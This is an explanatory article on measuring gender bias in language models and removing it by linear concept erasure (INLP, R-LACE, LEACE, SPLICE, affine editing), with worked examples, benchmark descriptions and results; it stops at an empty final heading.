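# Removing gender bias from large language models by linear concept erasure: what it removes and what remains

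## What is gender bias in a language model, and what would removing it mean?

Gender bias in a large language model is a systematic tendency to associate people, jobs, traits or activities with women or with men when the text gives no grounds for it. The model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to continue whatever text it receives, and it learns stereotypes from that writing the same way it learns grammar and facts. One proposed remedy is linear concept erasure, in which researchers look for the direction in the model's internal vectors that carries gender and subtract it, usually without retraining the model.

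Much of the literature does not define "bias". *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers from four major research venues and found no working definition in 155 of them. Most of those 155 offered only a mathematical score instead. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) is more precise. It studies polarization within a category, in which a model links some professions, such as nurse, with women and others, such as electrician, with men, although the prompt contains no gender cue.

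### Hidden states, directions and probes

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from the tokens before it. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. From the last token's hidden state at the final layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. This process, called next-token prediction, is how a model writes a story or a job recommendation.

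A hidden state is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector of length one. Erasure methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept people would recognise corresponds to a direction. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) describes the usual way to find one, which is to compare the hidden states for pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "man" and "woman". If the differences between them mostly point the same way, their shared direction is the gender direction.

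The projection of a hidden state h onto a direction v is the dot product h·v, which measures how far h lies along v. Suppose a toy hidden state has two entries, h = (3, 4), and the gender direction is v = (1, 0), with positive values on the female side. The projection is 3. Subtracting that component, h − (h·v)v, leaves (0, 4), which has no component along the gender direction and keeps its other entry. A real gender direction runs across many entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

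Real models are messier than the toy case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, in which nearly all features are directions and different features are at right angles to each other. In practice, a feature's direction can change from layer to layer, and the right angles are rarely exact. If the gender direction points partly along the nursing direction, subtracting gender also removes a little of the nursing feature.

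To test whether hidden states contain some piece of information, researchers train a probe, a classifier whose only input is the hidden state. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and compares it to a threshold, while a nonlinear probe can draw a curved boundary. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work by Marks and Tegmark in which a linear probe separated true statements from false ones across many topics. A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract the information from the hidden state, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

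### Fact, stereotype and grammar

A model given "My friend is a nurse" will often continue with "She", although nothing in the sentence gives the friend's gender. If the prompt begins "My sister is a nurse", "She" is correct, because a sister is female by definition. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, use the term factual gender for words such as "woman" and "sister", and stereotypical gender for words such as "nurse" and "pilot". Words in the second group only suggest a gender, and may suggest a different one in another period or culture. The distinction is not always clear. Veloso and Schütze follow the field's habit of treating a name like Mary as factual, but concede that the inference can be wrong about a given person.

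A stereotype can be statistically accurate. In the US labour figures that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) used to sort occupations in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, 90% of nurses were women. A model that wrote "she" for nine nurses in ten would match the workforce. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that the models they tested, before any correction, gave nurses almost exclusively female continuations. Anyone who builds a test for bias has to decide first whether matching the workforce would be good enough, which is a question of values. The usual answer is that a model should favour neither gender when the text doesn't indicate one.

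Grammatical gender is a separate matter. French nouns and adjectives have masculine or feminine forms, so written French requires a choice between "ami" and "amie". English has no such system, so "my friend" is neutral. French writers commonly use the masculine for mixed groups or for people whose gender they do not know. Doyen and Todirascu (2026), in *Man Made Language Models?*, tested six models on generic French instructions and found a bias towards these masculine generics in about 28% of responses when the instruction contained none, and in about 79% when it contained them.

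An erasure method should therefore remove only some of a model's gender information, although its name suggests removing all of it. It should stop the model from associating "nurse" with "she" but preserve the association between "sister" and "she".

### Encoded and expressed bias

Encoded bias is the gender associations that researchers can measure in a model's hidden states, and expressed bias is the gender associations in what the model writes or decides. Bouchouchi and colleagues measured both with the same prompts. They combined fourteen professions with six neutral openings, such as "Someone I know", and generated ten continuations of each prompt, which gave sixty short texts per profession. A larger model labelled each text female, male or neutral from explicit cues such as pronouns. The expressed score is the number of female texts minus the number of male texts, divided by the total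 number of texts, so it runs from −1 to 1. For the encoded score, they projected the hidden state of the prompt's last token onto the gender direction and averaged over the six openings.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, nurses and librarians fell on the female side of the gender direction, and electricians and programmers on the male side. The professions that leaned furthest in the hidden states also tended to lean furthest in the text. Categories with no obvious link to gender, such as diseases and months, leaned little in either. Earlier studies had reported weak or inconsistent relations between bias in the hidden states and bias in the text. Bouchouchi and colleagues suspect this is because those studies measured the two on different prompts and datasets. That is plausible, though their evidence comes from three fairly small models.

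Bias in a model's representations and bias in its outputs are not interchangeable, even if they are closely related in one set of prompts. Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) warn in *BBQ* that biased representations do not by themselves indicate that the outputs will be biased.

### Female characters in AI-written stories

Newer models still have this problem. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models, all in use in late 2025, complete a very short story in which an animal says it must go somewhere and the model supplies what happens when it arrives. They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (farm, kitchen, river or store) and the temperature, a setting for how random the output is. They ran every combination fifty times, producing 23,800 stories, and used software to identify the pronouns that referred to the animal.

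The animal was female in 513 stories (2.2%) and male in 9,673 (40.6%). In the remaining 57.2%, the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. When 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data-journalism outlet, completed a nearly identical version of the river story, 13.4% of them made the animal female. The models did so in 2.8% of their river stories, about a fifth of the readers' rate.

| | Neutral or no pronoun (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered stories (%) |
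|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | under 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Human readers | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, changes how the models compare. On Bouchouchi and colleagues' expressed score, Mistral's model (−0.28) does slightly better than Anthropic's Claude (−0.31) because it avoids gender more often, but it produced only nine female characters in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Bouchouchi and colleagues deliberately treat an all-neutral output as equal to a balanced one. Finkley and colleagues object to this standard, arguing that heavy reliance on neutral wording can erase female characters while male ones remain.

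The researchers suspect that developers trained the models towards neutrality to guard against bias. The evidence is indirect because most of the models are proprietary. As Walsh put it in UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), "we can only poke at them from the outside".

### Four common tests

Research on debiasing leans heavily on four English-language tests, and they measure rather different things.

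Bias in Bios is a collection of 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) removed the opening sentence of each biography, which names the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They then compared how often the classifiers were right for women and men in the same job. One simple classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons.

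Zhao and colleagues built WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences in which a system must decide whom a pronoun refers to. Some sentences fit gender stereotypes about occupations, and others go against them. In a similar sentence, "The receptionist thanked the mechanic because she had fixed the car", "she" refers to the mechanic, against the stereotype that mechanics are men. A system passes if it is equally accurate on both kinds of sentence, though Zhao and colleagues note that passing does not prove a system free of bias.

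*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) gives a model sentences with a gap and three ways to fill it. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft", which fits the stereotype, "determined", which goes against it, and "fish", which is meaningless. A stereotype score of 50 means that the model prefers the stereotype half the time. A model choosing at random would also score 50, so the test uses the meaningless option to check basic competence. Veloso and Schütze point out that the test has drawn extensive criticism.

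BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about nine social categories. In one item, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class, and the question is who is bad at maths. The correct answer is "unknown" until another sentence provides the missing information. BBQ's bias scores run from −100 to +100, and values near zero indicate little bias (*Beyond Bias Scores*, 2025).

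### Three meanings of "removed"

A claim that some method has removed gender from a model can mean any of three things:

- No probe can read gender from the hidden states.
- The model no longer uses gender when it computes an output.
- The outputs no longer differ between women and men, or no longer lean towards one gender where the text states none.

If no classifier could predict gender from the hidden states at some layer, nothing the model computes from those hidden states could depend on gender. Experiments usually show much less, for example that a linear probe fails at one layer, where a nonlinear probe may still succeed. Making gender fully unreadable would also remove information the model needs. The model could no longer use "she" to refer back to "my sister". It would also lose some information about occupations, because occupation and gender are correlated. Only 14.6% of the surgeons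 in the Bias in Bios test data are women, so a hidden state that identifies a surgeon is also evidence about gender.

A probe can also find gender information that the model does not use, because researchers train the probe only to find gender.

A classifier can also use gender information without producing a visible gap between women and men. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that one of their classifiers placed some weight on the word "women" even for occupations where it recognised women and men about equally well. They reasonably drew this conclusion from the weights, although weights are only a rough guide to what a classifier relies on.

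A model can also produce gender-balanced text while its hidden states still contain gender associations. When Bouchouchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama (trained it further on examples chosen to reduce bias), the expressed score for electricians moved from −0.90 to −0.17. The associations in the hidden states shrank but stayed above the level that random directions would give. Asking the model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s brought strong bias back into the text.

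Gender is also hard to remove because many parts of a text can reveal it. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. Classifiers could still tell women from men with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, partly from words such as "husband" and "mother". The gaps between women and men in the same occupation narrowed, but some remained large. The experiment edited only the text, but erasing a direction from hidden states has the same problem if the model can recover gender, or a proxy for it, from what remains.

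### Binary gender, mostly in English

Almost all of this evidence treats gender as having two values. Of the 189 papers that Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, 151 examined gender, and 138 of those used a strictly binary version, often because the available labelled data had no other categories. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier survey of 176 articles, more than 93% of which treated gender as binary. The method also builds in this assumption, because a direction drawn from "man" to "woman" has two ends and no obvious place for a person who is neither.

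Most of this research also focuses on English, as *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) noted. Tests designed for English do not carry over easily to other languages. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) describes the problem in Finnish, which uses a single pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so a test that compares the two does not work. French and Spanish pose the opposite problem, because it is hard to write a prompt without any gender marking.

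## How is a gender direction found and projected out?

Researchers estimate a gender direction from labelled examples and then subtract it from the model's vectors. The basic formula for the subtraction is

x' = x − ((x·v)/(v·v)) v

where x is the original vector, v is the gender direction and x' is the edited vector. This is the same subtraction as in the toy case of h = (3, 4), except that dividing by v·v allows v to have any length. Mathematicians call it an orthogonal projection. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose v and in how much of it they subtract.

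### Principal components of word pairs

The approach began with word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-dimensional embeddings trained on Google News in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. In these embeddings, subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king" or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

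A single pair of words gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction because words have other meanings ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man, daughter/son and Mary/John, and ran a principal component analysis on the ten differences. This analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the next, and so on. They used the first component, which accounted for most of the variation, as the gender direction, g.

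They then made two edits. The first, "neutralize", applies the orthogonal projection to every word that ought to be neutral and rescales the result to length one. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "sister", keep their gender component. The second edit, "equalize", applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". If μ is the average of the pair, and the subscript g marks a vector's component along the gender direction, each word w in the pair becomes

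w' = ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) · (w_g − μ_g)/‖w_g − μ_g‖, with ν = μ − μ_g

Both words receive the same vector ν outside the gender direction and are placed at equal distances in opposite directions along it. Subtracting μ_g matters because "male" was also on the female side in these embeddings, only less far along than "female", so the two words would otherwise have received identical vectors.

After both edits, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather". But the embeddings also lose legitimate differences within a pair. For example, "grandfather" is used as a verb in "to grandfather a regulation", and "grandmother" has no such use. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore offered a softer version of the edit.

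The method relies on a list of gender-neutral words. Such a list is feasible when each word has one vector. In a language model, however, the hidden state for "nurse" depends on the rest of the sentence, so a word list cannot be used to tell whether the gender component of that state reflects a fact about the nurse or a stereotype.

### Removing a classifier's direction again and again

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, replaced the hand-picked pairs with trained classifiers. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

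1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Project w out of every vector, using the basic formula with v = w. The classifier's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so it can no longer tell women from men.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no new classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

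In iterative nullspace projection, the nullspace is the set of vectors for which a classifier's weighted sum is zero. Each round removes one direction at right angles to the earlier ones, so n rounds remove n dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe, another widely used set of word embeddings. A linear classifier separated male-leaning from female-leaning words perfectly before the edit, but with only 49.3% accuracy afterwards. They also found that ten rounds of INLP lowered accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked differences, such as "woman" minus "man", lowered it only to 80.7%, so classifiers evidently find gender cues that people don't think of.

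Even a successful result holds only on average over the whole dataset. A classifier that can't predict gender across all the biographies in a collection may still predict it among the nurses alone. For the Bias in Bios test, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation. They ran 300 rounds on vectors from BERT, an earlier language model often used for classification. Removing that many dimensions is likely to remove other information too.

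### A game between a predictor and a projection

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, found that so many rounds were unnecessary. Their method, R-LACE, treats erasure as a minimax game, in which one side minimises a quantity that the other side maximises:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, g⁻¹(θᵀP xₙ))

Here xₙ is the n-th vector in the data and yₙ is its gender label. P is a matrix that projects out a chosen number of dimensions, and θ holds the weights of a linear predictor. The function g⁻¹ turns the predictor's weighted sum into a prediction, such as a probability, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty for wrong predictions. The goal is to choose θ to make the total loss small and P to make it large. INLP optimizes only θ, then projects out the direction the predictor used.

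The game is hard to solve directly because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection matrix, which rules out many standard optimisation techniques. R-LACE therefore allows all such averages too. It alternates between small improvements to θ and to P, and after each change to P it moves P back to the nearest allowed matrix.

On BERT vectors for the biographies, a linear classifier could identify gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing one direction found by R-LACE was enough to reduce that to 52.5%, which is no better than always guessing the more common gender (53.5%). INLP left accuracy at 99.0% after one round and needed about 100 rounds to match R-LACE. The principal-component method hardly affected gender prediction on GloVe vectors, even with ten components removed.

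Ravfogel and colleagues found an exact solution for one version of the game, in which the predictor is a linear regression. The direction to remove is the covariance between the vectors and the gender label. With two genders and vectors centred on their mean, this direction is the difference between the average vector for women and the average vector for men.

The difference between the two groups' mean embeddings is the easiest direction to compute. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, projected it out directly, a method they call Mean Projection. One such projection prevented linear classification about as well as 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It also disturbed the embeddings less, changing the nearest neighbours of fewer words. INLP did better on one test of associations between names and topics.

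### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph et al., 2023) proved why the difference between averages is the right thing to remove, using a property called linear guardedness. A set of vectors linearly guards gender if, under any convex loss, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if averaging two predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

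The central theorem is that vectors linearly guard gender if and only if the mean vector for women equals the mean vector for men.

Equal means are sufficient to stop any linear predictor, b + w·x, from predicting gender better than a constant guess. The predictor is linear, so its average prediction for women is its prediction for their mean vector, and the same holds for men. If the two means are equal, both groups have the same average prediction, c. Because the loss is convex, each group's average loss is at least the loss from guessing c for everyone in that group.

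Equal means are also necessary. Let z be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let p be the share of women in the data. Under cross-entropy, the best constant guess is p. If the predictor starts from this guess and gives the vector x a small weight, the expected loss changes at the rate

E[(p − z)x] = p(E[x] − E[x | woman])

where E denotes an average over the data. If the constant guess is already the best linear predictor, this rate must be zero. The women's mean must then equal the overall mean, and so must the men's.

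The theorem explains why INLP takes so many rounds. The direction a classifier uses is generally not the difference between the means, so removing it leaves the means unequal, and a new classifier can still use the difference to predict gender.

The guarantee covers convex losses but not accuracy. Suppose that along some direction three quarters of women have the value +1 and the rest have −3, while three quarters of men have −1 and the rest have +3. Both groups average zero, so by the theorem these data linearly guard gender. Yet a rule that labels positive values female and negative values male would be right 75% of the time. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues defined guarding by accuracy, and under their definition these data do not guard gender.

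The two definitions can also disagree in the opposite direction, because a probe can be no more accurate than a constant guess even when the vectors still contain linear information about gender. For example, most of the surgeons in Bias in Bios are men, and a weak cue might raise the probability that a particular surgeon is a woman from 15% to 30%. "Man" is still the better guess, so the cue lowers the probe's loss without improving its accuracy.

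The theorem also concerns population means, which researchers have to estimate from a sample. The edit therefore makes the means exactly equal on the data used to fit it but only approximately equal on new text.

### The LEACE formula

Many different edits make the two means equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (plus a constant) that does so with the smallest average squared change to the vectors:

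x' = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

- E[x] is the average vector in the data.
- W is a whitening matrix, which transforms the data so that all directions have the same variance and none are correlated. It equals (Σ^½)⁺, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of entries varies together. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse wherever one exists.
- P is the orthogonal projection onto the gender direction in the whitened data. If Σ_xz is the covariance between the vector's entries and the gender label, then P = (WΣ_xz)(WΣ_xz)⁺.
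- W⁺ reverses the whitening.

The formula centres the vector, whitens it, isolates the part that is correlated with gender, reverses the whitening and subtracts the result from the original. With two genders it simplifies to

x' = x − [δᵀΣ⁺(x − E[x]) / (δᵀΣ⁺δ)] δ

where δ is the difference between the two means. LEACE moves a vector along the same direction as Mean Projection but by a different amount. Mean Projection removes everything along δ. LEACE uses the rest of the vector to work out how much of that component comes from gender, and removes only that much.

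For example, let z be gender, with +1 for women and −1 for men. Let e be another feature, such as whether the text is about medicine, that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 for either gender. Suppose the model stores them as the vector x = (z + e, e). The mean of x is (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men, so the gender direction lies along the first entry.

| z | e | Original x | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
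|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | | 2 | 1 |

Orthogonal projection deletes the first entry and leaves (0, e). LEACE also uses the second entry, which is e. The covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so LEACE subtracts from the first entry the difference between the first and second entries, which is exactly z. The result is (e, e), which no longer contains gender but keeps the medical feature in both entries.

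INLP does worst here. The best classifier also computes the first entry minus the second, but INLP projects out that direction, so both entries become e + z/2, which still contains gender. A second round removes the only dimension left, which erases the medical feature along with gender.

The vectors (0, e) and (e, e) contain the same information, so a linear classifier retrained on either kind of edited vector without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that this holds for all projections that remove the same directions.

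It does matter if the rest of the model is left unchanged, because a later layer may depend on e being in the first entry. On Bias in Bios, an unedited BERT classifier identified occupations with 81.3% accuracy. Without retraining, accuracy fell to 78.4% after SAL, which is equivalent to Mean Projection for two genders, but only to 81.1% after LEACE. With retraining, the methods were statistically indistinguishable. These edits are usually meant to avoid retraining a large language model, so LEACE's smaller change is an advantage.

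### From one vector per text to one per token

The BERT experiments use one summary vector and one gender label for each biography. Erasure is harder in a model that generates text, because it has a hidden state for every token at every layer.

It is unclear what gender label the token "the" should have in a sentence about a woman's career. Karvonen and Marks (2025) point out in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that labels for each token are often unavailable, which limits the direct use of LEACE, so they averaged over all the tokens in texts about each group instead. Holstege and colleagues fitted their projections using only the last token of each prompt, then applied them to every token. The theorem covers only the kind of hidden states used for fitting, so equal means at the ends of prompts do not guarantee equal means in the middle of a sentence.

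The edit also has to run at every token, because a language model's layers pass information between tokens. If it ran only at the last token, the next layer could copy gender information back into that token from an earlier "she".

Even an edit at every token may not last, because each layer performs nonlinear operations on the hidden states. If gender information survives in a form that linear classifiers cannot detect, a later layer can make it linearly detectable again.

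### Concept scrubbing

Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They run a set of texts through the model's first layer, fit LEACE to the hidden states there and edit them. They then pass the edited states to the next layer, fit LEACE to its output, and repeat until the last layer. The order matters because an edit at one layer changes the hidden states at all later ones. Fitting every layer on the original model and then applying all the edits together may leave some of the concept behind.

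They tested scrubbing on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, instead of gender. Software can label these for each token automatically, which solved the problem of scarce labels, and they used about four million tokens for fitting. They then measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, the results were:

| Edit at every layer | Bits per byte |
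|---|---|
| None | 0.69 |
| Random directions, same number | 0.69 |
| LEACE | 1.73 |
| SAL | 3.24 |
| For comparison: predicting from token frequency alone | 2.90 |

Removing random directions did no harm, so the damage comes from what the edit removes rather than from editing itself. SAL and LEACE both remove all linear information about parts of speech, yet SAL left the model worse than a baseline that ignores context. Small differences between projections evidently add up over many layers. Belrose and colleagues say INLP cannot be used this way because it deletes so many dimensions that the model's output becomes gibberish. In one of their tests on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17.

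Scrubbing gender would probably do less damage than scrubbing parts of speech, because grammar depends heavily on parts of speech. This experiment does not test that, and Belrose and colleagues called for trials on narrower concepts.

### Directional ablation and affine concept editing

Work on large language models often uses a simpler edit. At each layer, researchers average the hidden states for texts about women and for texts about men, take the difference, and scale it to length one to get a direction u. Directional ablation then subtracts each hidden state's component along u while the model runs:

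x' = x − (x·u)u

Ablation applies Mean Projection inside a working model. Its weakness is that it sets the component along the gender direction to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Suppose this component averages 5 in the hidden states for women and 3 in those for men. Ablation sets every component to 0, which is far from both averages and which later layers may rarely have received in training.

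Affine concept editing sets the component to a chosen value b instead:

x' = x − (x·u − b)u

Karvonen and Marks set b to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, which is 4 in this example. A hidden state at 5 then moves by 1 instead of 5. In their preliminary tests, plain ablation worked on two open models, Google's Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it damaged Google's Gemma-3 models so much that they could no longer give valid answers. The affine version worked on all of these models. Karvonen and Marks suspect that the Gemma-3 models are more sensitive because their hidden states are exceptionally large.

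The choice of b does not affect how much gender information the edit removes, because b shifts every edited vector by the same amount and a classifier cannot use a constant shift to predict gender. The purpose of b is to keep the hidden states within the range that the rest of the model can handle.

Karvonen and Marks also divided each entry of the difference between the means by its standard deviation before scaling the result to length one. This helped preserve the Gemma-3 models' scores on a general knowledge test. The resulting direction no longer exactly matches the difference between the means, so removing it leaves the two means slightly apart. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, some linear information about gender must therefore remain. This may not be a serious problem for Karvonen and Marks, since they wanted to stop gender from affecting hiring decisions rather than erase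 every trace of it.

### Building the projection into the weights

An edit that runs at every token needs extra code whenever someone uses the model. It is often possible to change the weights once instead. When a layer takes in a hidden state, it multiplies it by a matrix of weights, M. If P now stands for the matrix that carries out the whole projection, then

M(Px) = (MP)x

so replacing M with MP has the same effect as projecting every hidden state before the layer uses it. If the edit also adds a constant, as affine concept editing does, that constant can go into the layer's bias term. Ravfogel and colleagues used this identity in 2020 to see what INLP had done to an occupation classifier. The words whose weights had changed most were "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", in that order, although some seemingly unrelated words had changed too.

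Changing one matrix is not enough in a modern language model. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so gender stays available to every unchanged matrix. An alternative is to change the matrices that write to the hidden state, replacing each matrix M with PM, where P projects out the gender direction. If this is done for every such matrix, including the one that turns tokens into vectors, and for any constants the layers add, nothing can write along the gender direction. This method requires the same direction throughout the model, whereas an edit at run time can use a different direction for each layer.

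### Preserving information that is correlated with gender

LEACE makes the smallest possible change to the vectors, but a small change can still remove something important. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLICE to protect information that the user names in advance. Let y be a label for that information, such as occupation or factual gender, and let Σ_xy be its covariance with the vectors. SPLICE looks for a matrix S that meets two conditions:

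SΣ_xz = 0 and SΣ_xy = Σ_xy

The first condition removes all linear information about the unwanted concept, as in LEACE. The second leaves the covariance with the protected label exactly as it was. Among all the matrices that satisfy both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the vectors least:

S = W⁺V(UᵀV)⁻¹UᵀW, with x' = E[x] + S(x − E[x])

W is the same whitening matrix as before. The columns of U span the directions orthogonal to the unwanted concept in the whitened data. The columns of V span the protected directions and every direction orthogonal to both the protected and the unwanted ones. A solution exists only if the protected and unwanted directions do not overlap after whitening. If the label to protect and the concept to remove have the same direction, no linear edit can separate them.

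The example x = (z + e, e) illustrates the second condition. Suppose the protected label is y = e + z/2, which depends mostly on the medical feature e but partly on gender z. The covariance of y with the two entries of x is (1.5, 1). LEACE produces (e, e), which removes gender but reduces the covariance to (1, 1). SPLICE also removes gender, but it keeps the covariance at (1.5, 1) by multiplying e by 1.5 in the first entry, which gives (1.5e, e).

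Holstege and colleagues tested whether SPLICE could remove stereotypes from Llama models while keeping factual gender. They used prompts such as "The plumber wanted that" and measured the odds of the model continuing with "he" rather than "she". Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score. For example, "plumber" scores high for male stereotype, and "waitress" is factually female. The table gives the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he" after an edit at the last layer. A factor of 1 means the score has no effect.

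| | Llama 2 7B, stereotype | Llama 2 7B, factual | Llama 3 8B, stereotype | Llama 3 8B, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.59 | 15.71 | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 | 5.90 | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SAL, LEACE and SPLICE all nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, reversing it slightly. They differed much more on factual gender. SAL removed most of its effect, LEACE kept more, and SPLICE kept the most in both models.

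However, SPLICE changed the effect of factual gender, which rose by about half in Llama 2 7B and fell by about 30% in Llama 3 8B. When Holstege and colleagues edited the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B instead of only the last, the effect reached 78.17, five times the original. The mathematical guarantee covers the covariance in the hidden states, not the probabilities of the words the model produces. The kind of exaggeration in the small example may explain part of the increase.

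On WinoBias, the researchers used SPLICE to remove information about whether a sentence fits the stereotype while protecting information about the correct occupation. It improved accuracy more than the other projections in two of three Llama models, with large gains on sentences that go against the stereotype. It performed worse as it was applied to more layers. They suspect this is because protecting 40 occupations leaves the projection less freedom to keep its changes small.

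## Can gender still be read from the model's representations afterwards?

Gender can usually still be read from a model's representations after a linear edit. LEACE provably stops linear predictors from beating a constant guess, but Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) found in *MANCE* that small neural networks could still tell women's biographies from men's in LEACE-edited hidden states. The networks' accuracy averaged 74.3% across 13 language models, compared with 53.9% for always guessing the more common gender. Newer, nonlinear methods bring accuracy close to that baseline, but they usually remove some information about occupation too. Classifiers trained on the edited vectors still treat women and men somewhat differently.

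### Equal means, different distributions

LEACE makes the average vector for women equal to the average vector for men, but the two sets of vectors can still differ in every other respect. Suppose each vector has a single entry, x, which is −1 or +1 for people in group A and −3 or +3 for people in group B, with all four values equally common. Both groups average 0, so no linear predictor can achieve a lower log loss (cross-entropy) than a constant guess. But the absolute value |x| is 1 for everyone in A and 3 for everyone in B, so it separates the groups perfectly.

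A neural network can easily compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU is a common building block that outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. The average of |x| is 1 in group A and 3 in group B, so a linear predictor that receives |x| instead of x can tell the groups apart. A later layer can make gender linearly detectable again in this way.

In this example, even a simple threshold beats chance. The rule "B if x is above 2, otherwise A" correctly classifies everyone in A and half of B, for an overall accuracy of 75%. This is consistent with the LEACE theorem because the theorem covers log loss, not accuracy.

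Groups A and B differ in variance, which is 1 in A and 9 in B. Groups can also differ only in how two entries of a vector are related. If women's vectors are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) with equal probability, and men's are (1, −1) or (−1, 1) with equal probability, each entry has the same distribution for both genders, but the product of the two entries is always 1 for women and −1 for men.

### Early evidence from word embeddings

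In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg found that after the projection proposed by Bolukbasi and colleagues, the embeddings of words with female stereotypes still clustered together, apart from those of words with male stereotypes. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to words such as "receptionist". The projection had removed each word's position along only one direction, and stereotyped words resemble each other along many more.

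A better choice of direction helped only partly. When Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove one direction from GloVe embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to almost 50%, and the clusters became much less distinct. Two nonlinear classifiers, one of them a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units, still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy. The researchers also tested associations, such as whether words about mathematics are closer to male names than words about art are. The effect size fell from 1.57 to 0.80, so about half of the association remained.

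Ravfogel and colleagues recommended passing such vectors only to linear classifiers, for example the last layer of a network. That advice helps little when the edit is in the middle of a language model, because the later layers are nonlinear.

Their experiments also showed why leakage tests need a newly trained probe. They trained BERT to predict occupations while training a second network, the adversary, to predict gender from BERT's vectors. By the end of training, the adversary did little better than guessing, but new classifiers trained on the same vectors recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

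### How much gender LEACE leaves in newer models

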